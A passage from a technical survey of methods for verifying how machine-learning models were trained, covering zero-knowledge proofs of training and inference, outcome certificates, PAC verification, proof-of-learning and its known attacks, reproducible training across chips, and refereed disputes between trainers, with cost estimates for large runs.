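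This is still an exact proof of training, since the check accepts only the trees that the algorithm would have produced. It is possible because the finished model keeps the trees from every round, so the first ten trees show exactly where training stood after ten rounds. A neural network overwrites its weights at every step, so the same shortcut doesn't work there. On random forests, a simpler kind of tree model, ZKBoost's prover ran 3 to 6 times as fast as the closest earlier system.

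The same paper describes an attack on quantized proofs that don't check the range of intermediate values. Field arithmetic wraps around, so modulo 101 the sum of 60 and 60 is 19. A dishonest prover can choose intermediate values that wrap in this way to make a false model satisfy the proof's equations. ZKBoost therefore adds proofs that values stay within range throughout the computation, as any system that quantizes training must.

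### Where the time goes

Thaler's prover added less than 2% to the time of a large matrix multiplication, but provers for model training take hundreds or thousands of times as long as the training itself. In 2026, Xia and colleagues ran six provers to find out why, and attributed the slowdown to arithmetic in large fields, the size of the witness, the commitments, and memory.

The field matters most for systems based on elliptic curves, which use numbers about 256 bits long. Newer systems use fields of 31 to 64 bits. TensorZKP, a recent prover, rewrites field arithmetic as low-precision matrix products that can run on a chip's AI circuits. Its developers report a 36-fold gain over a prover that uses only a graphics chip's ordinary circuits.

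Commitments are slow because they involve every value in the witness. With one hash-based scheme, committing to 2^28 numbers (only about 1.1 gigabytes) and proving a claim about them takes 463 seconds on a high-end server processor.

In VeriLoRA, Xia and colleagues could separate the work that depends on the weights from the work that depends on the text. They varied the text from 64 to 2,048 tokens for a 7-billion-weight model:

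| | 64 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Opening commitments to fixed weights | 11.5 s | 11.5 s |
| Opening commitments to intermediate values | 6.2 s | 54.6 s |
| Total proving time | 38 s | 253 s |
| Proving time per token | 0.59 s | 0.12 s |

The theorem on matrix products predicts this pattern, because longer texts spread the work on the weights over more tokens. The prover is slow because of the time it spends on each value. A 2,048-token fine-tuning step on this model involves roughly ten billion activations and gradients, plus several billion attention scores. In 253 seconds, an A100 at half its peak speed could do 4 × 10^16 training operations, so each value takes as much chip time as a few million training operations. The previous section's estimate for a whole run assumed 1,000 operations per value and gave an overhead of 5%. At a million per value, the same formula gives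 an overhead of 50 times the training work.

The ratio of proving time to plain training time is less certain. Xia and colleagues measured 5,000 to 11,100, well above the developers' figure of about 1,000. For 2,048 tokens, the measured ratio implies a plain step of 23 milliseconds. But an A100 needs about 92 milliseconds for the forward pass alone, even at its peak of 312 trillion operations per second, so the baseline seems to cover only part of the model. If the 253 seconds of proving time cover the whole model, the true ratio is nearer 700. But they may cover only a single layer, because proving time rises by only 29% for the 13-billion-weight model, which has 25% more layers, each 25% wider. In that case, a full step would take over two hours to prove.

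No single improvement would remove most of this time. VeriLoRA spends nearly half its time opening commitments for short texts, while lookups take the largest share for long ones. zkLLM, a prover for forward passes, spends 44% of its time on long texts recomputing the model in finite-field arithmetic. In a third system, sum-check takes 80–85% of the time. Xia and colleagues cite a prover whose developers made sum-check eight times as fast, which made the whole prover only 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast. They also tried four software changes to zkLLM, some of which helped and some of which hurt, and the total time went from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds.

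Memory capacity is a tighter limit than the time spent moving data. Moving data took at most 8% of the time wherever Xia and colleagues measured it, but a VeriLoRA step for 13 billion weights and 2,048 tokens needs at least 45 gigabytes of memory, so it won't fit on a 40-gigabyte chip. The step takes 327 seconds on an 80-gigabyte chip.

### What a fast forward pass takes

The best recent evidence that these factors can shrink comes from proofs of running a model. On November 2, 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, which proves that a particular model produced a particular answer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports that it handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100 chip for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion for any one token. A proof for 1,024 tokens is 19 megabytes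 and takes 17 seconds to check. FlashProve needs about nine seconds for 1,000 tokens on this model. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours for the same task.

FlashProve still uses about 72 times as much chip time as ordinary serving, and 94 times under the heaviest load tested. Ticong explains in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the baseline is prompt processing, in which a model reads many tokens at once. This is a fair comparison for training because the forward pass also processes many tokens at once. The vendor Attestable reports a similar speed. Its prover handles 53 tokens per second on one H100 for a 31-billion-weight model. Multiplying tokens per second by the number of weights used gives 1.6 trillion, compared with 1.9 trillion for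 FlashProve. Xia and colleagues note that Attestable works directly with products of 8-bit whole numbers, which suggests that much of the gain comes from choosing number formats that suit both the chip and the proof.

The forward pass is a third of the training computation. If proving the backward pass took the same effort per operation, proving a whole training step would also take about 72 times as much work as running it. On the same cluster, proving the 14-day run at the EU threshold would then take nearly three years. FlashProve commits to the weights once, in 39 minutes, and can then prove about 16 million requests, but in training the weights change at every step, so the commitment would have to be repeated. Each new commitment would take 250 times as long as the forward proof for a batch with one 1,024-token text, but would add less than 2% to the 40-hour forward proof for a batch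 of 16 million tokens.

FlashProve also runs the model with 4-bit weights. A typical training update is much smaller than the smallest change a 4-bit weight can represent, so the developer would need to keep and prove a more precise copy of the weights. The developer also couldn't train in floating point and prove an integer version afterwards. Ticong describes a test of 192 answers in which no answer generated in floating point matched the integer model's first choice at every token. In training, such differences would change the weights and carry over into every later step.

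### Growth with the number of steps

All the neural-network systems here prove each step in full, and folding the proofs together does not reduce that work. At Kaizen's speed, proving 10,000 steps takes 104 days and produces a single proof of 1.63 megabytes. For VFT, one pass through its 200,000 English examples in batches of 64 is 3,125 steps, which take 15 to 27 hours to prove.

Some work can be shared between steps. LoRA leaves the large matrices unchanged, so a prover could merge many openings of the same commitment into one. zkDL's stacking shortens commitments by a factor of about the square root of the number of stacked tensors. But each step produces new activations, and the prover must still read and encode all of them. For a model of fixed size, proving work therefore grows in proportion to the number of steps, as training compute does. Avoiding this growth entirely means no longer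 proving every step, as Liang and colleagues do when they certify only the finished model's loss on given texts.

Overhead could still be sublinear if proving a step becomes relatively easier as models grow, and VeriLoRA's results hint at this. From its smallest model to its largest, the number of weights and the compute for a text of given length both rise by a factor of 4.3. The total time for proving and commitments rises from 278 to 803 seconds, a factor of 2.9. This is closer to the growth in activations, which increase by a factor of 2.4 because they depend on depth times width. However, these two models come from different families and use different activation functions.

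### Limits of the benchmarks

The two growth rates in that comparison differ by a factor of only 1.8, and measurements of a single system can differ by that much. Xia and colleagues estimate from a single layer that zkLLM would take 25.5 minutes to prove a forward pass of a 7-billion-weight model, while zkLLM's developers report 13.4 minutes for a 13-billion-weight model. Xia and colleagues used a different version of the code and a slightly different chip. They also warn that published times for different systems are not directly comparable, because the fields, security levels, number formats and text lengths all vary.

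A system may also run fast because its code omits a check. When Xia and colleagues changed the weights in the version of zkLLM they tested, it still accepted the proofs because it did not tie the weights to the claim. Long runs also need a stricter security level than a one-step benchmark. If each false step passes with probability 2^−100, the chance that at least one of a million passes is about 2^−80, since a million is about 2^20.

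ZKBoost trained decision trees with whole-number arithmetic and came within 1% of the usual accuracy. VFT raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2–3% when training small add-ons to existing models that had already been trained in floating point. These results also provide little evidence about whether a large model would learn equally well from random weights over hundreds of thousands of steps.

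A clearer test of growth would widen the model from 512 to 16,384 while keeping the same prover, field and architecture and using large batches. If the theorem on matrix products holds in practice, the ratio of proving to training should fall by a factor of about 32, far more than differences between implementations could hide.

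## Certificates of the result instead of the process

An outcome certificate covers only the finished model, so no one has to prove every training step. It may also be more useful than a proof of training. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, imagine a client who pays a company to train a model and needs to know whether the model is good. A proof that the company ran the agreed program would not establish this, because the data could be skewed, and even correct training on good data can produce a poor model.

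"Good" could mean that the model is close to the best possible for a given dataset, passes an auditor's own tests, or is nearly as accurate as any model of the same kind. Each meaning has its own protocol, which keeps different parts of the original claim about training.

### Close to the optimum

*Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model's weights lie within a distance ε of the weights that minimize the loss on a committed dataset, without anyone needing to know those optimal weights. For example, a model with one weight w might be trained on a single record, (1, 6). The loss is half the squared error, ½(w − 6)², plus a penalty of ¼w² that discourages large weights. Its gradient is 1.5w − 6, which is zero at w = 4. If the developer submits w = 4.1, the gradient is 0.15. Because the gradient changes by 1.5 for each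 unit of w, the verifier can conclude that the optimum is 0.15/1.5 = 0.1 away.

This works for any strongly convex loss, meaning one shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point and no flat stretches. For some number m, the gradients at any two points must differ by at least m times the distance between the points. The true m is usually unknown, but adding a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights to any convex loss guarantees that m is at least λ. The verifier therefore checks that

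    ε ≥ (1/λ)·‖∇L(w)‖

where ‖∇L(w)‖ is the length of the gradient over the whole dataset. In the example, λ is 0.5 and the bound is 0.3, which is three times the true distance but safe.

Tan and colleagues designed this test partly to stop developers from trying many seeds and keeping the one that gives the answer they want. They trained logistic regression models with 1,000 different seeds and looked at confident predictions (probability outside 45–55%). On one dataset, at least one seed reversed 13.5% of them. None of 1,000 random models within 0.01 of the optimum reversed any. A proof of training could also prevent this attack by deriving the seed from a random number chosen by the verifier, as described earlier.

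Rounding could make the gradient look smaller than it is, so the prover replaces each value with a range that must contain it and uses the upper end of the final range. The resulting certificates prove distances of 0.0073 to 0.0084. Almost all of each distance is the allowance for rounding, which was 0.0066 to 0.0082 in a separate test.

The proof took between 13 minutes and 4.9 hours on five datasets of 30,000 to 1 million records. Tan and colleagues compared it with a proof of all 1,000 passes over the data. In a proof system that works with bits, the full proof needs about 246 times as many of the gates that dominate running time as the new proof. In one that works with field elements, it needs only 3.7 to 4.6 times as many multiplications. Both ratios are below 1,000, although the new proof reads the data only once, probably in part because it computes with ranges, and multiplying two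 ranges takes four products instead of one. Tan and colleagues also estimate that Garg and colleagues' prover would need 145 hours for 1,000 passes over a dataset that took their own proof 4.9 hours, but they call the comparison rough because the proof systems differ. Tan and colleagues' proof is not succinct either, since one party sends the other 203 gigabytes for the largest dataset.

The test saves computation by replacing many passes over the data with one. Developers often train large language models on most of their data only once, so computing the gradient over the whole dataset would take about as much work as training did. The test would therefore save little computation for these models, even if their loss were convex.

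The loss of a neural network is not convex, and Tan and colleagues state that their method does not apply to neural networks. For example, a network with two weights in sequence predicts u·v·x, and its loss on the record (1, 1) is ½(uv − 1)². At u = v = 0, changing either weight alone has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero. The loss there is 0.5, although u = v = 1 would reduce it to 0. A penalty on large weights doesn't help, because its gradient is also zero at that point. An untrained network with both weights at zero would therefore pass the test with ε = 0. There is also no single optimum to be close to, because u = v = −1 is as good as u = v = 1.

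*Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) also certifies a claim about a model relative to a committed dataset without relying on the prover to follow prescribed training steps. Sharpness is how quickly the loss rises as the weights change, and researchers use it as evidence of how well a model will handle new data. A sharpness measurement does not rule out much better weights elsewhere.

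For convex models, a certificate of the result can still prove much of the training claim. It covers the dataset, the loss function and the final weights. It omits the starting weights, the seed, the order of the data, the optimizer and the number of steps, but an accepted model is within ε of the optimum regardless of these choices.

A developer can pass the test with a false dataset, because the commitments to the data and the finished weights are made together. Suppose the developer trains on the records (1, 2) and (1, 10), with the loss averaged over them. The optimum is again w = 4. The developer can then commit to (1, 5) and (1, 7), which have the same optimum, and pass the test. Forging a dataset this way is easier than forging a training history, because the false records need to satisfy only one set of equations instead of one per step. Requiring the developer to commit to the data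 before training would prevent this. Undeclared data could then move the model no more than ε from the optimum for the declared data.

### Commit first, take the test afterwards

zkLLMPoT, which Liang and colleagues published in October 2026, works for language models because it doesn't ask whether better weights exist. It proves only how well the committed weights perform on texts that the auditor chooses:

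1. The auditor chooses a measure, such as the loss on the next word, and a range of acceptable results.
2. The developer fixes the architecture and commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts and sends them.
4. The developer runs the model on them, commits to the activations, and reports the result.
5. The developer proves the forward pass from the last layer back to the first, using sum-check and lookups. The auditor checks that the claims about neighbouring layers match and that the last ones agree with the commitments and the test texts.

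The order of steps 2 and 3 prevents the developer from adjusting the model to the test. The order doesn't help if the auditor takes the texts from a public benchmark that the developer has already trained on, so the texts should be new.

With one A100 chip and a 512-token text, proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking takes less than half a second. These times are sums of separate benchmarks of the network's main operations on synthetic numbers, not timings of a complete proof. For the larger models, Liang and colleagues interpolated some of the times from measurements at other sizes. Committing to the weights takes another 138 to 206 seconds for the smaller models, but the developer does this only once per model. The times could probably fall a lot, since zkLLMPoT handles about 4 tokens per second at 13 billion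 weights, while FlashProve handles about 110 on a newer chip with a model that uses 17 billion weights per token.

The work doesn't depend on the number of training steps. With 104 times as many weights, proving takes only 8.3 times as long. Commitment time grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, at 124 to 142 seconds per billion. At that rate, committing to the 289-billion-weight model from the earlier example would take 10 to 11 hours on one chip, compared with 5.5 million chip-hours for training it. If the number of weights grows as the square root of training compute C, the commitment work grows as C^(1/2), far more slowly than the C^(5/6) estimated for proving the matrix products of a whole run.

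The certificate proves almost nothing about how the model was trained. Liang and colleagues state that the relation they prove leaves out the training data, the backward pass and the optimizer, and they warn against reading the certificate as a guarantee of the model's provenance. It covers only the architecture and final weights of a copy of the model rounded to whole numbers. Xia and colleagues therefore class the system as a training audit, not a proof of training steps.

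The developer can also commit to an earlier version of the model and prove that the new one does better. Liang and colleagues cite published results in which further training on biomedical text cut the loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99. A difference that large would be good evidence that the developer trained the model on biomedical material, but it would not show which texts were used.

### How many test questions

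A model's loss on one text is weak evidence of its general performance. An auditor could use about 10,000 random questions to reliably tell a model that gives acceptable answers 90% of the time from one that does so 88% of the time. At 50 seconds per proof, proving every answer would take one chip nearly six days.

Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026) show in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* that an auditor can check far fewer answers. The developer grades all 10,000 and sends the results, and only afterwards does the auditor pick some at random to check. If 8,800 answers were acceptable but the developer reports 9,000, at least 200 grades are false, and checking 300 at random has a 99.8% chance of finding at least one of them. Combining this method with proofs like those of zkLLMPoT would reduce the proving time to about four hours.

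In general, the number of questions needed to detect a difference of g grows as 1/g², and the number the auditor must check grows as 1/g. Couteau and colleagues prove that neither number can grow more slowly, except that fewer questions may be enough when the success rate is close to 0 or 1. If the questions are synthetic, a shared random generator can reduce the auditor's work, because the auditor then needs to generate only the questions it checks.

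Human graders make this harder, since the developer's graders and the auditor's may disagree even when both are honest. Couteau and colleagues' method still works if the average disagreement is less than half of g. If the graders disagree on 2% of answers, the method can't detect a difference of 2% between models. All of these results assume that the model doesn't change after the auditor draws the questions, which a commitment to the weights ensures.

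### Nearly the best in its class

A test score doesn't show whether the developer could have done better. A classifier that is wrong 15% of the time may be the best possible for a noisy task or very poor for an easy one. Goldwasser and colleagues address this with PAC verification, named after "probably approximately correct", a standard definition of learning.

Let D now stand for the source of the data, from which both parties can draw random labeled records, and let H be a class of classifiers. L_D(h) is the share of records that a classifier h gets wrong, and L_D(H) is the lowest share that any classifier in H can reach. After an exchange of messages, the verifier accepts some classifier h or rejects. The protocol must satisfy two conditions for every source D, every margin ε and every failure probability δ:

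    with an honest prover:  Pr[accepts an h with L_D(h) ≤ L_D(H) + ε] ≥ 1 − δ
    with any prover:        Pr[accepts an h with L_D(h) > L_D(H) + ε] ≤ δ

The second condition holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power. Estimating L_D(h) takes only a modest number of fresh records, but L_D(H) is harder to estimate because it depends on every classifier in the class.

For a simple class of models, the prover can supply a short certificate that every model in the class has at least a certain error rate. A threshold classifier, for example, answers yes when a number x is at least t, and no otherwise. Suppose 15% of all records have x below 0.4 and the label yes, and another 15% have x above 0.6 and the label no. A threshold of 0.4 or more gets the whole first group wrong, and a lower threshold gets the whole second group wrong, so every threshold is wrong at least 15% of the time.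 The prover names the two groups, and the verifier confirms their sizes with a few records.

Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to classifiers made of d thresholds side by side, for which the prover names d pairs of groups. Learning such a classifier takes a number of records proportional to d, but the verifier needs only about √d, apart from logarithmic factors, because it only has to test whether the group sizes match the prover's list, not estimate each one. The test can use pairs of records that fall into the same group. These start to appear after about √d records, much as shared birthdays do in a fairly small crowd. For d = 10,000, the verifier needs roughly 100 records instead of 10,000, before constants.

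That protocol guarantees only that the classifier's loss is at most twice the best possible, plus ε. *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* (Mutreja and Shafer, 2023) removes the factor of two for a related class of classifiers, which answer yes on any of d intervals. The verifier saves data, but the honest prover uses on the order of d² records, more than learning requires.

The saving also has limits. Mutreja and Shafer prove that the verifier needs at least on the order of √d/ε² records for every class with VC dimension d. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For some classes there is almost no saving. Goldwasser and colleagues construct a class that can be learned from about d records, up to logarithmic factors, and whose verifier also needs at least on the order of d. Every classifier in it labels exactly half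 of the possible inputs "no". If the correct label is always "yes", the best classifier is the one whose "no" inputs occur least often. The verifier can't confirm that a classifier is the best without learning a good deal about how often different inputs occur.

These limits wouldn't rule out PAC verification for neural networks, but the efficient protocols cover much simpler classes. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) gives a general protocol in which the verifier sends its own labeled records to the prover, which then uses GKR to prove that its classifier is nearly the best in the class on those records. The verifier needs about as many records as a learner would. For a deep network, the prover would have to show that no other weights do much better, and there is no known efficient way to do that in general.

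Mutreja and Shafer offer a more practical standard, which requires the model to do about as well as a named training algorithm would on average. The training algorithm is again part of the standard, but only as a benchmark. The developer may have used a different one, provided the result is as good.

*Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) removes the exchange of messages, so any user can check a certificate against their own data. The method covers algorithms that learn only by asking for averages over the data, including a form of gradient descent. The developer publishes all the answers, and the user reruns the algorithm with them and checks that they also fit the user's data. If the algorithm asks for k averages, the number of records the developer needs grows roughly as √k, while the number the user needs grows only as log k.

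Although the method saves data, the user's computing time is about the same as the original algorithm's, and an auditor of a large training run mainly needs to save computation. The certificate would also be very large. If each component of each gradient counts as one question, the example run with 289 billion weights and 360,000 steps involves about 10^17 questions. Even at one byte per answer, the certificate would fill 100 petabytes.

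### Claims that only history can settle

| Part of the training claim | Closeness to the optimum | zkLLMPoT | PAC verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Covered, but the developer may choose it after training | Not covered | Replaced by fresh records from the same source |
| Starting weights, seed and data order | Not covered, but their effect is at most ε | Not covered | Not covered |
| Architecture and loss function | Covered | Architecture covered; the auditor chooses the measure | Class of models and measure of error covered |
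| Optimizer and number of steps | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Final weights | Covered | Covered, in rounded form | Covered |

The argument that auditors care about outcomes is convincing for many purposes. A hospital buying a model to read scans needs it to be accurate on its own patients and has little reason to ask which random seed was used in training. Couteau and colleagues show that auditors can check accuracy, fairness between groups, calibration and harmlessness in much the same way. An outcome certificate can also reveal that a model performs badly even though its training was flawless.

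The argument fails when the claim is about how the model was trained. Different datasets can produce the same weights, so no test of the weights alone can prove a developer's promise that a model never trained on certain medical records.

A test can still provide evidence. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) describes a way to prove whether a model passes or fails Min-K%, a test for whether the model was trained on a given text. It uses the words to which the model gave the lowest probabilities. Most unfamiliar texts contain a few surprising words, so if even the least likely words have fairly high probabilities, the model was probably trained on the text. The proof reveals the verdict but not the model or the score.

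A negative result is weak evidence that the text was left out of the training data. A model can learn from a text without memorizing its wording, and a developer who expects the test could train the model to assign low probability to a few of its words. Cryptography ensures that the developer computed the score correctly, but not that the score reliably indicates what was in the training data. The same limitation applies to Liang and colleagues' suggestion of using a low loss on a text as a sign that the model has memorized it.

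Liu and Sharma's method has a similar limit. A verifier can use their training log to expose a developer who falsely claims to have withheld a record, but only with access to the training data as well as the model weights.

A certified loss also cannot show how much compute a training run used, because a better algorithm or cleaner data can produce the same loss with fewer operations. A developer who wants a model to look small can make it do badly on the auditor's test, and zkLLMPoT would then correctly certify the poor result.

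## Re-execution experiments: logs, spot checks and disputes

An auditor can check what happened during training by repeating part of it and comparing the results. Repeating a step takes about as much computation as the original, whereas current cryptographic proofs take hundreds or thousands of times as much. But the auditor must see the weights and the data, and must decide which steps to repeat and how closely the results have to match.

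### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed the best-known method of this kind. They wanted to settle who owns a stolen model and to check the work of strangers who each train part of a model. The trainer saves the weights every k steps. For every step, it also logs which records were in the batch, a hash of those records, and settings such as the learning rate. The verifier then works through the log:

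1. It checks that the starting weights look random, or that they come with a valid log of their own.
2. For each pass through the data, it measures how far the weights moved between saved checkpoints and picks the Q largest moves.
3. It loads the checkpoint before each of these moves and repeats the k steps that followed.
4. It rejects the log if any result is further than a tolerance δ from the next checkpoint.

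The tolerance is necessary because chips round differently from one run to the next. Jia and colleagues trained two image classifiers for 78,000 steps each, then repeated the training with the same data, order and starting weights. They measured the gap between the original and repeated weights as a percentage of the distance between two independently trained models. The gap was 0.1–0.2% after one step, but by the end of training it was 96% for the smaller classifier and 82% for the larger one. Software settings that force reproducible operations reduced the smaller classifier's gap to 57% but made no difference to the larger one's. The verifier therefore has to compare short stretches of training, each starting from a saved checkpoint.

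If one pass through the data has S steps and the verifier checks Q stretches of k steps in each pass, it repeats a share Qk/S of the run. With a checkpoint after every step and Q = 1, the verifier repeated 200 of the 78,000 steps, or 0.26%. But saving 78,000 copies of the weights takes a lot of storage. Jia and colleagues found that one checkpoint per pass, which developers often save anyway, still kept the error well below the yardstick. But each pass then has only one stretch, so checking one stretch per pass means repeating the whole run.

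The verifier checks the largest moves to catch gluing, the joining of two separate runs. A thief could glue a short run from random weights to a brief fine-tuning of the stolen model. The jump at the joint is much larger than any real training step, so checking the largest move in each pass finds it. Checking 200 random steps instead would have only a 1 in 390 chance of finding it.

This defense proved weak. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *On the Fundamental Limits of Formally (Dis)Proving Robustness in Proof-of-Learning*, demonstrated two attacks. One hides invented steps within the tolerance, and the other manipulates which steps the verifier checks. Zhang and co-authors had also published an attack on the tolerance. A tighter tolerance would reject more honest logs, and nobody has a model of rounding noise precise enough to determine what the tolerance should be.

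Fang and colleagues also explain why no one has proved the method secure or insecure. Proving it either way would require settling whether knowing the final weights makes it easier to find a second training path that leads to them, which is an open problem in learning theory. They conclude that a secure version probably needs more cryptography, in particular commitments to the dataset. Even a secure version would only guarantee that a forgery takes at least as much computation as honest training. That would discourage a thief who wants to save money, but a developer hiding forbidden data may be willing to use more computation.

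The same objection applies to *PoLO* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which avoids repeating any training steps. The trainer divides the run into stretches and hides a mark in the weights during each one. Each mark is derived from a hash of the weights at the end of the previous stretch. Checking the marks takes 1.5–10% of the computation that earlier methods need, and the verifier never sees the data. Forging a proof takes 1.1 to 4 times the resources of producing an honest one. The marks are evidence that someone trained the model in stages, but not that they used the declared dataset.

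### Traces of the data in the weights

Choi and colleagues check the data more directly. They found that a language model does unusually well on text it has just trained on and that this advantage fades as training continues. If a developer says the model trained on a batch of records between two checkpoints, the loss on those records should drop more from the first checkpoint to the second than the loss on records the model has never seen.

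The verifier can also estimate how many declared records the developer left out of training. It first finds the level of improvement that 90% of unseen records reach. Omitted records should behave like unseen ones, so about 10% of them should fall below that level. If 5% of all declared records fall below it, at most about half were omitted. If almost none do, the model trained on nearly all of them.

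Choi and colleagues sample 1% of the records in each stretch. The tests need the equivalent of four loss calculations per sampled record, and each takes about a third as much work as training on the record, so the total is 4 × 1% × 1/3, or about 1.3% of the training compute. They tested the method on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, trained on 8.8 billion tokens with 18 checkpoints. The estimate distinguished honest stretches from ones in which the developer had skipped as little as 5% of the data. It also exposed checkpoints forged by averaging two real ones.

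The verifier then retrains the stretches that look suspicious in these tests. With 18 stretches, retraining each one takes about 5.6% of the original run's compute, far more than all the tests together. Choi and colleagues state that the verifier's work grows at most linearly with the amount of training.

Undeclared data is harder to find because the verifier can't test records it doesn't know about. It can only check whether the weights moved further than expected. In the GPT-2 experiments, this check detected a stretch of training with 50% more text of the same kind and another with 5% added computer code. Smaller additions can go undetected, including ones that install a backdoor.

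### How many steps to check

Suppose that a fraction f of the steps in a log are false, and the verifier repeats k steps chosen at random after the trainer has committed to the log. Each choice misses the false steps with probability 1 − f, so all k choices miss them with probability

    (1 − f)^k

If 1% of the steps are false, 459 checks leave a 1% chance of missing them all. The number of checks needed does not depend on the length of the run, so they repeat less than 0.05% of the training in a run of a million steps and less than 0.005% in a run of ten million.

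If only one step in a run of a million is false, the same 459 checks have a 0.046% chance of finding it. For a 99% chance, the formula gives about 4.6 million checks, more than there are steps, because it allows the verifier to pick the same step twice. A verifier who never picks the same step twice needs 990,000 checks, because the chance of finding a single false step is then the share of the run that the verifier re-executes.

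In a glued log, the only false step is the jump, but it conceals the entire training of the final model. Unlike the encoding in a cryptographic proof, a log of ordinary checkpoints doesn't spread this error.

The formula also shows how the work grows. Let T be the number of steps, so that each takes C/T operations:

| What the verifier wants | Steps to repeat | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| To catch a fixed fraction f of false steps | About ln(1/ε)/f | C·ln(1/ε)/(f·T) |
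| To repeat a fixed share φ of the run | φ·T | φ·C |
| To catch one false step with probability 1 − ε | (1 − ε)·T | (1 − ε)·C |

Here ε is the acceptable chance of a miss. The work in the first row grows more slowly than C if longer runs also have more steps. The work in the other two rows is proportional to C, so a run ten times as large takes ten times as much work to audit. A 5% audit of a run at the EU threshold takes 5 × 10^23 operations. That is 17 hours on the 16,384-chip cluster that did the training, or about four months on 100 of the same chips.

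Even the first row requires a checkpoint close to every step the verifier might choose. If the developer saves only 500 checkpoints, each check repeats up to 0.2% of the run, however long the run is, so the checks again add up to a fixed share of C. To avoid this, the developer must save more checkpoints for longer runs.

### Getting two chips to agree

Most of the successful attacks depend on the tolerance, which exact reproduction would make unnecessary. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way to get identical weights from different types of chip. Rounding differences start in the last few digits, so the method computes in 64-bit numbers and rounds each layer's result to 32 bits, which usually removes the differences.

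Rounding alone fails to make the results match when they fall on either side of a rounding boundary. Suppose the chips round to whole numbers, and the trainer's chip gets 2.4999 where the auditor's gets 2.5001. The trainer rounds down to 2, but the auditor would round up to 3. To prevent this mismatch, the trainer logs "down", and the auditor follows the log and also gets 2.

Copying every rounding direction would cause new errors. If the trainer rounds 2.9999 up to 3 and the auditor gets 3.0001, copying "up" would give the auditor 4. The trainer therefore records a direction only when its result is close to a boundary and otherwise writes "ignore".

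With this log, three types of Nvidia chip produced exactly the same weights. The tests covered a full training run of ResNet-50 (an image classifier with 23 million weights) and fine-tuning of GPT-2. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and the audit 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The log took about 20 megabytes per step for GPT-2 and about 95 megabytes for ResNet-50, although the auditor needed only around 20 of its entries per step.

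The size of the log is a problem for large models. Each GPT-2 step covered only 512 tokens, so the log took up about 40 kilobytes per token. If the log grows in proportion to depth times width, the example model with 289 billion weights would need about 7 megabytes per token, or some 40 million terabytes for its 5.8 trillion tokens. AI chips are also much slower with the longer number formats needed for the extra precision.

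The log also lets a dishonest trainer choose the rounding direction wherever the auditor's result is close to a boundary, and so select among slightly different models. Srivastava and colleagues argue that the trainer can't install a chosen backdoor this way, since every candidate comes from the agreed data and settings. They don't establish exactly what a trainer could achieve.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need for a log by using the same order of additions on every chip. Its software library, RepOps, slows large matrix products by less than 30%. Training a Llama model with about a billion weights takes about 60% longer with RepOps, whether or not anyone audits the run.

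### Disputes between two trainers

Once honest runs match exactly, two parties can run the same training job and compare a single hash at the end. If the hashes differ, at least one party is wrong, and a judge with little computing power can find out which.

Suppose companies A and B train for eight steps from the same starting weights but end with different weights. Each has committed to a Merkle tree of its checkpoints. The judge asks both for the hash of their weights after step 4, and the hashes match. The hashes after step 6 differ, but those after step 5 match, so the dispute is about step 6. The judge loads the weights from after step 5, repeats step 6, and checks which company's hash is right.

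Each question halves the stretch in dispute, so a run of a million steps needs about 20 questions. A company that refuses to answer loses the dispute. Unlike random sampling, this search works even if only one step is false, because the second run reveals a disagreement and the search finds the step where it began.

Verde, a system for what cryptographers call refereed delegation, makes two changes to suit large models. The trainers don't need to save every step. They save N checkpoints, find the stretch where they first disagree, and rerun only that stretch with N new checkpoints inside it. They repeat this until they reach a single step. The reruns add up to

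    1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + … = 1/(N − 1)

of the original training, which is 5.3% for N = 20 and 1% for N = 100. For a model with 8 billion weights in 32-bit numbers, the checkpoints take up a few hundred gigabytes in the first case and a few terabytes in the second.

The other change reduces the judge's work by having both trainers hash the inputs and outputs of every operation within the disputed step, such as each matrix product. The judge then repeats only the first operation whose inputs match but whose outputs differ. For the example run at the EU threshold, a single H100 chip would take about 16 hours to repeat a whole step, but about 14 seconds to multiply the activations by one square weight matrix. The judge would still have to receive around 470 gigabytes of activations for that product, so the trainers would need to divide the product into smaller pieces.

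The judge accepts the correct result if at least one trainer is honest. If all are dishonest, the judge may accept a false result, and if they agree on the same false result, no dispute arises. The second trainer must therefore be independent of the first. It also needs the full dataset and recipe, which a developer may be unwilling to give a competitor.

In Verde, the client pays at least two companies to do the whole job, so total computation is at least twice that of training. RepOps adds an overhead of 60%, which raises the total to about 3.2 times. Srivastava and colleagues have the auditor repeat the whole run on its own machines, but only if the client suspects something. Their figures imply a total of 2.5 to 3.1 times normal training when there is an audit. The client would presumably pay the auditor, though a court could pass the bill on to a trainer who had cheated.

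A regulator could pay for the second run from public funds or a levy on developers, but the run would still require a second cluster of similar size or a very long wait. Repeating only one run in ten would reduce the average computation for re-execution to a tenth of C, which still grows in proportion to C. The judge does very little work because the second trainer has already done almost all of the checking.

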